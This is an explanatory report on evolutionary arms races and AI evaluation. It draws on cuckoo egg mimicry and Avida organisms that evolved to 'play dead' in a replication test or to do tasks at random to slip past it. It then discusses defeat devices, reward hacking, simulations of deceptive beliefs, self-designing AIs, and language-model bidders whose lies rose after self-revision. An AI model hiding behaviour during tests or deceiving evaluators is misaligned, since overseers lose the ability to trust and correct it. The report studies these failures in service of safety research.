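Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared eggs collected in southern Zambia, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, with eggs from 2007 to 2009. The range of colours, measured as a volume in a model of bird vision, had grown 5.4 times for prinias and 7.3 times for cuckoo finches. Larger recent samples explain part of this growth, but with samples of equal size both ranges were still nearly four times as large as before. Olive eggs had become more common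 among prinias, and cuckoo finches had gone from laying mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones.

If a parasite's eggs evolve to follow changes in its host's eggs, they should best match host eggs from the same period. The older prinia eggs were closer in colour to the older cuckoo finch eggs than to the recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were also closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs, but most comparisons with equal sample sizes did not confirm this. The two species' recent eggs matched less well in colour than their older eggs did, which suggests that prinia eggs were diversifying faster than cuckoo finch eggs could follow.

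Egg colours cannot become more extreme for ever. Spottiswoode and Stevens found that neither the host nor the parasite lays eggs of the average colour. They suggest that as parasites follow hosts towards the extremes, average eggs will become safe again and egg colours will cycle. But they compared only two periods, less than 40 years apart, which is not enough to distinguish part of a cycle from steady escalation. They also had no parasite-free population for comparison. Caves and colleagues, however, cite two populations of village weavers whose eggs became less varied within 200 years of being freed from brood parasites, as one would expect if parasites maintain the variety.

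### Escaping a mimic when someone else is the judge

Prinias have to recognise only their own eggs, so a prinia can benefit from laying eggs unlike any other bird's. Wasps are protected by what birds have learned about their appearance. A wasp with a new pattern may be easier to tell from its mimics, but birds that don't recognise it may attack it. Defended species therefore can't diversify as easily as prinias do, and have to evolve away from their mimics' appearance gradually, as a group.

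Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt argued in 2009 that warning signals may evolve to escape mimics. Bright colours could help because they make an animal easier to find. Being found harms an edible mimic more than a wasp, since a bird that tests the mimic will eat it.

Enaganti and Mishra (2021), in *To Mock a Mockingbird*, simulated such a pursuit with predators that learn which signals lead to good meals and prey whose signals evolve. The less rewarding prey's signals moved away from those of the more rewarding prey that copied it, but more slowly than the mimic's signals followed. This is the life-dinner principle again, since predators concentrate on the mimic wherever they can recognise it. When signals varied along only one dimension, three species ended up with the same signals and stayed there, because the predators could no longer tell them apart and so no longer selected for any change.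 With two dimensions, and two predators that each saw only one dimension, the signals of two prey species each moved in one direction and then turned in another, which could not happen with one dimension.

In this simulation each mutation moves a signal by at most one step, so the defended species can't escape its mimics in a single large jump. Real mimics also face limits that keep many of them imperfect, such as a lack of suitable variants, and they converge on the defended species' signal more slowly once predators stop responding to the remaining differences. When mimics are rare, there is little selection on the defended species to change its signal.

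### Which side an AI evaluator resembles

An evaluator judges signals, as a host bird does, but may be on the stronger or the weaker side of the race. The evaluator can seem slower to adapt. Enaganti and Mishra's prey pass through many generations in one predator's lifetime, and a training run can adjust a model thousands of times before anyone revises the detector. If the detector's verdicts are part of the reward, training adapts the model to a detector that stays the same. But people can replace a detector without waiting for a useful mutation, and a model with frozen weights cannot adapt until someone trains it again. So the model has the advantage while it trains against a detector, and the evaluator has it between the end of training and release.

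The consequences of error also seem to favour the model. Retraining may remove a behaviour that the evaluator catches, but an evaluator who misses one may lose very little, because the harm may fall on users or nobody may trace it to the test. A host that raises a cuckoo leaves fewer young whether or not it notices the mistake, so selection improves hosts automatically. An evaluator's methods improve only if someone discovers the miss and acts on it. False alarms delay a release at once, so a developer who counts only the visible losses could drift towards accepting every model, even where counting all the losses would favour a strict test.

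A single miss could be catastrophic, so an AI evaluator has far more at stake than a bird that loses a meal. These stakes strengthen the evaluator's side only if people act on them in advance, because selection works through repeated losses and a one-time disaster comes too late to improve the test that missed it. Unlike birds, people can anticipate such a disaster and improve the test beforehand.

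The evaluator lacks the drongo's main advantage in knowledge, a set of its own eggs for comparison, because there is usually no copy of the model known to be harmless. An earlier version can serve as a reference, but it may have the same fault. The evaluator is then closer to the classifier that had to separate cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs in general. But unlike a bird, an evaluator can repeat a test thousands of times, examine the model's internal computations and check what it was trained on.

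The cuckoo finch's chance of 1 in 16, or 1 in 6, assumes that it lays without regard to the eggs already in the nest. A 4-bit signature offers no protection against a forger that can see it before copying it. A language model may be in a similar position, because it may have been trained on published descriptions of a test or may infer from the questions what the evaluator wants.

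## Digital organisms in Avida that evolved to pass a test

Organisms can evolve to pass a test that uses the same questions every time, just as a brood parasite can evolve to match a host's eggs if they always look the same. In a system called Avida, Charles Ofria used such a test to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster than their ancestors. The programs evolved to "play dead" in the test and kept copying faster outside it. Unlike fritillaries and malaria parasites, they could have given up the behaviour that the test was meant to stop, because a program that copied itself no faster than its ancestors could also pass and survive. This case is therefore closer to the three-type model than most of the biological cases are.

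### Programs that copy themselves

According to Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, the system dates to 1993, when Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined the physicist Chris Adami to build it. Each organism in Avida is a list of instructions, its genome, that runs on its own simulated computer. Genomes usually have between 50 and 1,000 instructions, drawn from a standard set of 26. To reproduce, an organism sets aside extra memory, copies its genome there one instruction at a time, and splits the copy off as a new organism. The copying instruction makes mistakes at a rate the experimenter chooses, and each mistake replaces the right instruction with a random one. Any sequence of instructions will run, but many mutants can no longer copy themselves.

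The world has a fixed number of places, each with room for one organism. A new organism usually lands in an occupied place, and Avida deletes the organism that was there. Organisms that reproduce quickly therefore crowd out slower ones, without anyone having to score them. On the desktop computers of the time, a population of 10,000 could go through 20,000 generations in a day.

Organisms can also read in numbers, calculate with them and output a result. If the result correctly answers a task the experimenter has chosen to reward, Avida runs the organism and its offspring faster from the next reproductive cycle on. The standard tasks are nine logic operations on binary numbers. Avida checks only the answer, not the method. In an early version, the numbers had 16 binary digits, and some organisms evolved to guess at random because guessing often took less time than calculating. The developers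 then lengthened the numbers to 32 digits.

Quite complicated behaviour can evolve this way. The hardest of the nine tasks, which compares two numbers digit by digit, takes at least 19 instructions. When researchers rewarded only this task, it evolved in none of 50 populations. When they also rewarded the eight simpler tasks, it evolved in 23 of 50, each time with a different solution. Stopping in response to a particular number is probably much easier to evolve than this task.

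### A test after every mutation

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ofria studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A population under these conditions can improve by replicating faster, for instance by doing more tasks, or by becoming more robust, so that fewer mutations damage its members. Ofria wanted to study only robustness, so he tried to keep replication from speeding up.

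Ofria set the system to pause after each mutation, run the mutant alone in a separate test environment, and measure how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population. Replication rates could still fall, but he expected they could no longer rise.

Replication rates stayed level at first but then began to rise again, and Ofria took a while to find out why. The test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, while the numbers in the population varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers, so they looked dead in the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

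Organisms could pass the test by looking dead because the rule removed only mutants that were faster than their parents. Ofria had no need to delete organisms that had become slower or stopped, since they would die out anyway. Harmful mutations are common, so a program that halted in the test looked like another harmful mutant. Even a longer test could not have shown for certain that a program would never reproduce. Ofria and Wilke explain that Avida's test environment has to give up on a program after some time and count it as dead, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever reproduce.

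The rule also suggests how the habit could have spread. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop replicating when it encounters the test's numbers, and changes nothing else. The organism passes the test and does as well as its relatives in the population, where it rarely encounters those numbers. (A program that checked for one particular 32-digit binary number would encounter it by chance about once in four billion random draws.) The organism's descendants can then accumulate mutations that make them faster, because they all score zero in the test. If the system measured parents in the same test, the rule would also have protected the habit. An offspring that lost it would replicate normally in the test, appear far faster than its zero-scoring parent, and be deleted.

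In the three-type model, concealed types evolve from open ones, so they have few chances to arise if a test removes open types quickly. Ofria's first test removed open types as soon as a mutation produced them. If the habit spread as just described, removing them so quickly didn't help prevent concealment, because it began in organisms that didn't yet have the behaviour the test was meant to remove.

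### Doing a task only some of the time

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms had evolved to do the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of not doing it in the test. If it passed the test, it could do the task in the population and replicate faster.

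An Avida program cannot generate random numbers, but it can use random inputs instead. For example, a program that does a task only when the first number it reads is odd will do it about half the time.

A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows when this strategy pays. Let $q$ be the probability that an organism does the task, and $s$ the gain from doing it. Before any testing, the type then grows by a factor of $1+qs$ per generation, compared with organisms that never do the task. Let $m$ be the share of offspring that go through the test, which in Ofria's system were those with a new mutation. The test removes the ones that do the task while it is running, a share $mq$ of all offspring. The type therefore grows each generation by

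$$(1+qs)(1-mq).$$

With $q=0.5$ and $s=0.2$, this is 1.045 if the system tests a tenth of the offspring, and the type doubles in about 16 generations. If the system tests half of them, the value falls to 0.825 and the type dies out. The type spreads if $m$ is below $s/(1+qs)$, which is about 18 per cent here.

A type that always did the task could never become established, although by this formula it would grow even faster when the system tests only a tenth of the offspring. The first organism of any new type is a mutant, so it has to go through the test, and one that always does the task always fails.

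| Probability of doing the task ($q$) | Chance that the first mutant passes | Growth if 10% of offspring are tested | Growth if 50% are tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.010 | 0.969 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.045 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.074 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.080 | 0.600 |

High mutation rates make $m$ large. With an average of one mutation per genome in each generation, about 63 per cent of offspring carry at least one, if mutations occur independently. A type with $q=0.5$ then spreads only if $s$ is above about 0.92, so doing the task has to nearly double its replication rate. This is possible in Avida because the experimenter sets the rewards. The formula may also make the test look stricter than it was, because it assumes that a mutant caught doing the task always counts as faster than its parent. If the parent also did the task when the system measured it, the mutant would stay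 in the population.

Testing each mutant several times would have reduced the benefit of this evasion but not ruled it out. An organism with $q=0.5$ passes ten independent tests less than once in a thousand attempts. One with $q=0.05$ passes them about 60 per cent of the time but gains only a tenth as much from the task.

Finally, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer survive by halting in a separate test or by passing one by chance. Ofria was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to remove, so an organism could not hide it from the measurement and keep it.

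This fix suited Avida because a fast replicator did no damage before the system removed it. An AI model that leaks private data in real use does harm before anyone can measure the leak, so measurement in real use has limited value as a design rule for safety tests.

### Ofria's recollection as evidence

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and made the researchers behind them co-authors, including Ofria. His account is therefore first-hand, but it includes no data, so we don't know the number of populations, the mutation rates or the genomes of the organisms that stopped replicating in the test. The collection also favours surprising outcomes, so we can't use it to estimate how often populations evolve to evade a test and how often they comply.

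Ofria had told part of the story 15 years earlier, to the magazine Discover (2005). In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they met the test's inputs, whereas in the later one they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would have passed the test, because an organism that skips its tasks appears to replicate no faster than its parent. The magazine may have simplified, but the difference matters for how the evasion evolved, and a published genome would have shown which version was right. The earlier version also leaves out the second evasion and the fix. The two accounts agree on the main point, which makes it less likely that Ofria's memory of it had become exaggerated, but both come from him.

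The events belong to the research that led to Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. That study bred 40 pairs of populations. Each pair came from one ancestor, and one population mutated at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population replicated more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then let these types compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower type won once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring. The result concerns robustness, which Ofria's test was supposed to isolate, and isn't evidence for the evasions.

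Other anecdotes in the collection make the story more believable, because they also involve programs that evolved to satisfy a test in an unintended way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, favouring versions that pass more of the user's tests. Given a faulty sorting program and a test of whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and its competitors all got perfect scores.

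The sorting program, however, returned an empty list both in the test and outside it, so anyone who used it once would have seen the fault. The first evasion in Ofria's experiment is more troubling for a tester because the organisms behaved differently in the test than outside it.

### Whether it was a treacherous turn

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents Ofria's story as a real example of the "treacherous turn" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of in 2014. Bostrom was considering a plan to test a superintelligent AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. He objected that an AI with harmful goals would realise that good behaviour gets it released. It would cooperate until it was strong enough that human opposition no longer mattered, and only then reveal those goals.

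Muehlhauser uses the term more broadly, for any system that learns to detect when someone is testing or monitoring it, hides unwanted properties during that time, and shows them otherwise. Ofria's first evasion fits this definition if "learns" can include a population evolving over generations. Muehlhauser also recounts the second, but it doesn't fit, because an organism that does a task half the time detects nothing and behaves the same way inside the test and outside it.

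Neither evasion fits Bostrom's description of an AI that has a goal, understands what its testers will do, and waits until they can no longer stop it. Ofria's organisms had no representation of a tester, and they did not wait. Once past the test, they replicated faster, and he noticed because the rates were rising. An AI that was waiting would give no such warning. The organisms were also not hiding a surprising purpose, since faster replication is what one would expect selection to favour.

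If more capable systems might one day deceive their testers on purpose, crude early examples are useful warnings, and the dramatic name may help people remember them and take them more seriously. But the name implies planning, the most disputed part of Bostrom's argument, and Ofria's case involved no planning. Ferrara's term "defeat device" describes the first evasion better because it doesn't require intention.

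The organisms' inability to plan gives the tester only limited reassurance. Random inputs made the first habit useless, and no single organism could work out a new response. The population still produced one, because mutation kept supplying variants and the test kept selecting among them. If a tester keeps changing a test and selecting on its results, a population can therefore find ways around it as persistently as an individual that reasons.

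### Digital prey that evolved to look poisonous

Ofria's test stayed the same until he changed it, but *From Cues to Signals* (2014) reported another Avida experiment in which the predators evolved along with the prey they judged. The experiment began with no predators and with prey that sent no false signals.

The prey moved about a grid eating food, and had to collect ten units before they could reproduce. Mutation could give an organism an instruction to attack others, and its first kill made it a predator. Predators got a quarter of the food their victims had gathered. The system assigned each newborn prey to one of three classes. Half were poisonous, a quarter were safe to eat, and a quarter were potential mimics, which were also safe. Predators could see these classes, but mutation could let potential mimics display another class's appearance. Mutation could also restrict a predator's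 attacks to prey of a particular appearance.

A predator that ate poisonous prey lost a share of its stored food, and the researchers called this share the poison level. At a level of 0.1, a predator with nine units would drop to 8.1. It would then have to eat eight young prey that had gathered one unit each before it could reproduce. The researchers tried nine levels from 0.01 to 1, with 30 runs of about 4,200 generations at each level.

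Predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the poison level was below 0.2. Above 0.2 they nearly always did, and from 0.4 upwards they did so in every run. Potential mimics changed their appearance at levels of 0.1 and 0.2 but showed a clear preference for looking poisonous only at 0.3 and 0.4. Predators could see prey classes at every level, but displaying a false one benefited prey only where predators acted on it.

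Some potential mimics did not evolve to look poisonous, even at high poison levels. The share that did settled at a steady value, as frequency dependence would predict. When the researchers disabled mimicry in separate runs, predators evolved to avoid poisonous prey at lower poison levels. With mimicry, the poison had to be stronger before avoidance was beneficial, but above that level predators kept relying on appearance even though some prey only looked poisonous.

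The researchers then made the disguise unreliable, so that predators saw the false appearance only 10 per cent of the time and the true class otherwise. Some prey still evolved to look poisonous, but far fewer did. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, their share was 29 to 41 per cent of what it had been with a perfect disguise. The researchers conclude that even very imperfect mimicry can protect prey. That is plausible, since the disguise took so little effort that an occasional escape could make it worthwhile. But some prey had also looked poisonous at low poison levels, where they had little to gain from it, so chance mutations may account for some of the remaining mimicry.

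The experiment is in some ways less like nature than its results suggest. The researchers supplied the three appearances and the instruction for switching between them, so the organisms only evolved to use a disguise they had been given. Because a mimic could change its whole appearance at once, the system is poorly suited to showing that mimicry can evolve gradually, without a large first jump in appearance, as the researchers argue. They also fixed the share of each class at birth, so mimics could not outbreed the poisonous prey. A mimic's offspring could be poisonous, which makes the two classes more like members of one family than like wasps and hoverflies.

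The exact poison level at which avoidance evolved shifted when the researchers let predators keep a tenth or a half of their victims' food instead of a quarter, but the overall pattern stayed the same. With a tenth, only 92 of 270 runs produced at least 100 predators, so there was often little selection on the prey.

### Trying something else

Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, found that prey in Avida often escaped predators by behaving differently rather than by evolving more elaborate disguises. Over about 19,500 generations, they compared 30 populations of prey that evolved with predators to populations that evolved without them.

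Attack rates on the prey fell by about a third. Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4 per cent of their actions on what they sensed, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that evolved without them. But attack rates kept falling even in long periods when this share hardly changed. In those periods the prey were evolving new combinations of moves and turns that were no more complex than the old ones. In 27 of the 30 populations, they eventually settled on a way of moving that clearly differed from any in the predator-free populations. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase, to distinguish it from an arms race in which each side's traits become more extreme.

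The two evasions that evolved in Ofria's experiment look more like a strategy chase than an arms race. The second, doing a task at random, was not a refinement of the first, recognising the test. It may be simpler, and it worked because the new test blocked only the first. A tester who prepares for a cleverer version of the last evasion could therefore miss a simple one of another kind.

Prey that had evolved with predators also did better in worlds without predators, even against prey that had evolved in such worlds. When Wagner and colleagues made the two groups compete there, the typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 competitions, and the typical population that had evolved without them won 7. Senses that had helped prey to flee were apparently also useful for finding food. When the researchers made food invisible, the fitness of the prey that had evolved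 with predators fell by about 10 per cent, while that of the others hardly changed.

Selection by an inspector can therefore make a population better at things the inspector never examined. It is less clear that a safety test would do this. Avida's predators attacked whole organisms and so rewarded any skill that helped prey escape, whereas a test for one narrow behaviour may reward little beyond showing no signs of that behaviour.

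## How far training an AI model resembles natural selection

Ofria's organisms mutated at random, lived in a population and started with no information about the test. By contrast, a language model's weights change in a calculated direction, a training run usually produces only one model, and the text it learns from describes many tests. Some of these differences make concealment more likely than in evolution, and others less likely.

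### Gradients and mutations

Training programs adjust a model's weights by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error (or, in reinforcement learning, the expected reward), then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the result. Mutations aren't directed towards improvement. Most are harmful or have no effect, and natural selection keeps the few that help.

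*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as selection because it accumulates small improvements. It answers the objection that the gradient biases the variation by arguing that the process still meets the usual conditions for selection, though nobody would call it natural. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random weights a network starts with as the variation, from which training strengthens the useful patterns. The closest link is a mathematical one in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). The paper analyses a method that makes small random changes to a network and accepts or rejects each one according to its effect on the error. Averaged over many runs, this method follows the same course as gradient descent, even without a population.

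Gradient descent can still be far faster than natural selection. In a network with $n$ weights, only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a random step's length lies along the best direction, which is about one part in 32,000 for a billion weights. Half of all random steps make the score worse. In the three-type model, a strict test could succeed by removing open types before a lucky mutation produced a concealed one. Gradient descent depends much less on luck. If a series of small changes leads from open to hidden behaviour, and each one improves the score, training can follow it directly, which makes concealment more likely. Training can follow a path to honest behaviour just as quickly, so the outcome depends largely on which path improves the score faster at the start.

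Training also favours concealment because it tends not to change behaviours that the test never brings out. These behaviours have little or no effect on the gradient, so they may survive unless changes made for other reasons disturb them. In a population, by contrast, mutation gradually damages a trait that selection doesn't act on.

### One model and many outputs

In a population, types without a behaviour can outcompete types that hide it. A single model has no such rivals, so whether training first reaches an honest version or a disguised one, there is no other version to replace it. The result of one training run therefore depends more on chance than the result of selection in a population does, with no obvious bias towards concealment.

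There is still variation among the model's outputs, and equations from population genetics can describe selection on it. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project, trained two small language models to prefer risky gambles or to describe their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The project predicted the difference between the kept answers and the whole set as

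$$\text{spread} \times \text{agreement},$$

where spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the answers, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Forecasts based on the first round missed the final value by 0.118 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change missed it by 0.431.

By this formula, a judge can't select for a disguise that never appears among the answers, which makes concealment less likely. In one run where the answers had become nearly identical, the judge had no effect until the project added answers from the original model. But the project tested only two traits, and its method of keeping the best answers and training on them is closer to animal breeding than most reinforcement learning is.

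Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that evolution discards what animals learn during their lives. A jay that has learned to spot a moth doesn't pass the skill on in its genes. But training stores what a model learns in its weights, and the next round starts from those weights. A trick that worked against one test may therefore still be present at the next, which again makes concealment more likely.

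### Knowledge on both sides

Before any safety training, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, some of it about safety tests, monitoring and deception. Ferrara argues that the model learns from this text what an evaluation looks like. Moths have no comparable source of information about birds. This early learning makes concealment more likely, just as the earlier loss of HRP3 helped malaria parasites, because part of the disguise exists before the test does. Ferrara proposes training models from scratch with and without texts about testing and deception to measure how much those texts contribute.

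Developers can look inside the model, change what they reward, remove training data, or go back to a version from before the behaviour appeared. These options make concealment less likely, unless developers also reward the model for looking harmless inside, because training can then change the internal signs too.

Selection between versions is slower. It is also more like natural selection, because developers often can't predict everything a change will do, so they keep the versions that score well. With so few versions, this selection is unlikely to build an elaborate disguise from nothing. But it increases the risk of concealment, because developers can select versions using tests that played no part in training. Ferrara recounts that in April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released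 a different version to the public.

### Eicher's simulation

Jonathan Eicher simulates selection between model versions in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score $a$ and a true value $v$, which is its real effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm ($a>0$ and $v<0$). Models with higher average scores leave more copies, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

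In the simplest version, $a$ and $v$ follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of $\rho$. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25 per cent when the test score is uncorrelated with true value ($\rho=0$), about 10 per cent at $\rho=0.8$, and zero when the two are perfectly correlated.

With $\rho=0$, selection raised the deceptive share from 25 to about 35 per cent. We would expect a rise, because selection removes beliefs that score badly, and half of those that score well are harmful. If it removed every low-scoring belief and kept the rest in proportion, the deceptive share would double to 50 per cent. A belief counts as deceptive here if it is harmful but scores well, and no belief learns to hide anything during the runs. The simulation therefore models how selection preserves what a test misses, and we can learn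 little from it about how a disguise arises.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test score, so the test could not favour either. When Eicher set the deceptive cluster at 10 per cent of beliefs, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher calls this result troubling, and it looks like a threefold rise.

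Most of that rise comes from comparing two different quantities. The clusters overlap, so many deceptive beliefs come from outside the deceptive cluster. With the settings in Eicher's earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, 91 per cent of beliefs in the deceptive cluster count as deceptive before any selection, but so do 31 per cent of neutral beliefs and 8 per cent of benign ones. The table gives the resulting totals, assuming that the program rescales the clusters to add up to 100 per cent.

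| Setting for the deceptive cluster | Deceptive beliefs at the start (calculated) | Deceptive beliefs at the end (Eicher's result) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 52% | 55% |

On these figures, selection added two or three percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs, which was six or more.

Under the strongest selection, mutation, which swaps a model's beliefs for others from the pool, raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But in the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

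Finally, Eicher let the tests change. Evaluators who got better at matching scores to true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores also fell. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs had no significant effect on test scores and lowered true value. Only the combination of better evaluators, adaptive questions and mutation significantly reduced deception without lowering test scores. It lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value.

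Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. That conclusion depends on treating lower test scores as a loss, but a better test should give harmful beliefs lower scores. In the earlier write-up's settings, the combined run also had better evaluators, with a target correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, so some of the apparent synergy may come from them. Eicher also didn't test the measures in pairs. By the same settings, about 42 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the start, so even the combined run probably left a third or more.

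The most robust result is that the final deceptive share depended far more on how well the test tracked true value, $\rho$, than on how strong selection was. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and no mutation, the share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent as selection became fifteen times as strong. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 cut it from 35 per cent to zero.

### AI systems that design their successors

If AI systems design their own successors, variation no longer depends on mutation or small steps. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes descendants, and the amount of computing power people give those descendants sets their fitness.

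Fitness does not have to rise in this model, since a program could design a worse successor, which could design an even worse one. Harris proves that fitness does rise if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. The locked copies preserve the best designs found so far, and the population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

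Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators,

$$f=f_C+f_D,$$

and that the two vary independently. The sum is greatest when both parts are, so the population evolves to be as capable and as deceptive as it can.

This conclusion is almost built into the assumptions. Any quality, such as politeness, would also reach its maximum if it added to fitness and interfered with nothing else. The conclusion can fail if people give no computing power to systems they catch deceiving them. If capability contributes 10 to fitness and deception contributes 3, the three-type model's limit for open behaviour applies, and selection favours deception only while people catch fewer than about 23 per cent of deceivers.

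Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but accepts that systems might still exploit the objective measure. The organisms in Ofria's test evaded it even though it involved no human judgement. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to what people do. If a system could anticipate a test and design a successor to pass it, concealment would be more likely than in ordinary training, because the system could find disguises that no series of small improvements would produce.

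### Bidding agents that revise their instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) used real language models in *Evolving Deception*. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limits. A third model, acting as the client, saw only what the agents said and chose a winner. An auditor model, which could also see the profiles, then counted the false claims.

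After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers gave it no guidance in the neutral condition, steered it towards honesty in another, and steered it towards deception in a third. There was only one round of rewriting, and the models' weights never changed.

Before the revision, when the instructions didn't mention deception, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions already contained a lie, depending on the model. Afterwards, 90 to 98 per cent did. The share of conversational turns containing a lie rose more clearly, for example from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. Win rates rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent.

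Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The experiment had no population, so it could not test this. An agent that reads a transcript, works out why it lost and writes a new plan is learning by reflection more than by selection. The client also could not check anything, so lying carried little risk.

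Agents steered towards honesty could still win, and Gemini won every contract in that condition. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four in the neutral condition, although the claims appeared in a smaller share of turns. In new scenarios, strategies from the deception condition worked better than those from the honesty condition. The experiment is better evidence that competing to persuade an uninformed judge encourages lying than that selection creates it.

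### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

A lying bidder need not behave differently when someone is testing it, as a system with a defeat device does. Ferrara's formal definition has three conditions: a discriminator, a concealed swap and a gap. The discriminator is a property of the input that occurs at different rates in tests and in ordinary use, and the swap is the undisclosed change of behaviour that depends on it. The gap concerns the test's stated criterion, $\varphi$, whose average in the test has to exceed its average in ordinary use by some positive amount:

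$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\varphi]\ \ge\ \Delta>0.$$

A model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test does not have a defeat device, because its refusal reveals the change in behaviour. A model that only performs worse on unfamiliar inputs does not have one either.

The definition covers only some of what counts as concealment in this report. The coding assistant that stops copying files during tests but continues outside them would meet all three conditions. If it instead copied files in small pieces everywhere to get past the detector, it would meet none of them, and comparing its behaviour in tests and in use would show no difference.

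Ferrara collects 30 documented cases and classifies 19 as having emerged from training and 11 as the work of people. These numbers don't measure how common each kind is, because Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate different combinations of trigger and behaviour, with at most two cases per combination.

Ferrara also limits the comparison with camouflaged prey to structure and function. It does not imply that AI systems have biological fitness, mental states or a drive to preserve themselves. Ferrara offers it as an aid to understanding and leaves open how training produces such behaviour in any particular model. So the comparison can help researchers decide where to look for concealment, but it is not evidence that a given model conceals anything.

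### The case against evolutionary analogies

Pope mainly objects to any reasoning from resemblance. In a reply to critics on the page *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope defends the example of Evo-Inc, an imaginary carmaker so unlike a real one that it uses landmines as hubcaps. Evo-Inc's accidents are no evidence about other carmakers, however similar the cars look, because the causes are different. By the same reasoning, what evolution did to humans is no evidence about what training will do to AI.

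The differences between training and natural selection are a good reason not to borrow outcomes or rates from biology. Crickets fell silent in 20 generations, but we can't use that figure to estimate how many training steps a language model needs to learn to hide a behaviour. The argument that training can lead to concealment doesn't depend on biology, though. If a score depends on what a detector picks up, and training strengthens whatever raises the score, then training can reward a model for hiding a behaviour as well as for stopping it. Researchers can test both premises directly in AI training.

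In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute Dan Hendrycks's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection can work on computers, but disagrees about who does the selecting. In a talk for Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers can likewise select for helpfulness and against aggression, even in a competitive market.

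Domestication is a strong counterexample to the idea that selection must produce selfish creatures. It is weaker evidence that selection won't produce concealment, which doesn't require selfishness. The farmers who weeded rice paddies were intelligent and knew what they wanted, but they judged seedlings at a glance and ended up with a weed that looked like rice. Dog breeders live with their animals for years and see how they behave when nobody is testing them, so a dog that was gentle only during inspections would have had trouble passing as gentle. Whether AI developers remove an unwanted behaviour or select for models that hide it depends on how much of a model's ordinary behaviour they see before deciding to keep the model.

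## Experiments that train language models against a detector

Researchers have deliberately trained language models against detectors, then checked by other means whether the unwanted behaviour had gone. The results range from a model that became mostly honest to one that lied in nine out of ten answers and evaded the detector.

### A lie detector that labels the data

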